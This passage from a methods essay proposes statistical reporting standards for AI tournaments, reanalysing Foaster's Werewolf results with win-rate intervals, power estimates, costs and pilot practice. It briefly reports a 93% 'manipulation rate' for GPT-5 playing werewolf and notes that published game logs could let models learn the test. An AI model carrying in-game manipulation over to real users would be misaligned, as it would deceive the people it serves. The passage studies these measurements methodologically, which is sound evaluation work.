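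Researchers can also mark which experiments they added later. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists the number of runs for each experiment and separates the experiments in the original submission from those added in response to reviewers. Marking them takes one extra column in a table and helps readers judge which experiments the researchers planned before they saw the data.

### Rewriting a headline claim

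Foaster's Werewolf tournament, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, is a good test of the proposal because it is small but has a clear winner. Each pair of its seven models played ten games. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 scored 1,492 Elo points and won 96.7% of its games. It also reported ten games per role for each pair, which would give each model more than the 60 games Foaster states. A table of games by role and opponent would have prevented this confusion.

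GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%), with a Wilson interval of 89% to 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 38 wins (51% to 74%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash third with 31 (39% to 64%). GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about five standard errors and remains convincing after correcting for all 21 pairs of models. The gap between the two Gemini models is only 1.3 standard errors. For two models with win rates near 50%, a tournament of this size could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 26 percentage points, or 35 with the correction.

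GPT-5 lost only two of its 60 games, so it won at least eight of ten against every opponent. But an 8–2 result against one model would not be significant on its own. The evidence that GPT-5 was the best of the seven comes from all 60 games together.

The Decoder also reported that GPT-5 had a manipulation rate of 93% on both the first and second days. If this rate comes from the model's 30 games as the werewolves, it represents 28 of them, with an interval of 79% to 98%. The difference between the two days would have a margin of about 13 points, so a noticeable fall in the rate could have gone undetected.

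A headline claim that followed the standard could read:

> GPT-5 won 58 of 60 games of six-player Werewolf (95% interval 89% to 99%), playing ten against each of six other models, with each side made up of copies of one model. It was the strongest model in this pool. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 games and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 31, a difference too small to rank them. The results measure success at this game, not deception alone.

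The rest of the report would give the village's win rate in self-play, the failed moves, the exact prompts and any versions of the game that Foaster tried and dropped. In the new, longer claim, GPT-5 still ranks first, and only the order of the models behind it becomes less certain.

### Cost, retired models and pilots

The obvious objection is that few independent researchers can pay for enough games. At Patel's average price, the 785 games needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about $41,000 for one pair of models.

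Under the standard, researchers should make only the claims their games can support, but there is no minimum number of games. Large differences can be detected with few games. If one model truly beats another 92% of the time, as Patel reports for GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 4.6, ten games cost about $520 and have an 81% chance of producing a significant result. Researchers who can afford only ten games per pair can therefore still sort models into tiers and publish the result.

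Most of the items take very little work to report once the games are over. *MINDGAMES* released logs of 29,571 games containing 243 million tokens, which is roughly a gigabyte of text. Publishing logs carries a risk, because future models may be trained on them and learn the test. Researchers could hold back some games and give them only to auditors.

Providers may also retire a model before a long study ends. This makes the rankings less useful in practice, and an unfinished schedule can mean that models have faced different opponents. Singh and colleagues found this problem on a large scale in Chatbot Arena, which had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

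Playing in complete rounds limits the damage if a provider withdraws a model partway through a study. With eight models, a round in which every pair plays both sides takes 56 games. After ten rounds, every pair has played 20 games, so the results remain balanced even if a model then disappears. Using models with downloadable weights as fixed opponents also helps, since no provider can withdraw them. However, the four fixed agents in the *MINDGAMES* test are small. If strong models beat them almost every time, researchers can't use the test to rank those models.

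Small pilots remain useful under the standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs to find bugs and check the logs before spending more. Ten games work well for this because a fault that affects 20% of games has an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of them. A pilot can also show what a game costs and how often replies fail.

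Pilot results are misleading when researchers use them to choose the prompts or rules and then count the same games in the final ranking. The network advises evaluators to tune their methods on one set of test items and report results from another. For a tournament, that means settling the prompts and rules first, then playing new deals. Researchers should publish the pilot games, but label them as such and keep them out of the ratings.
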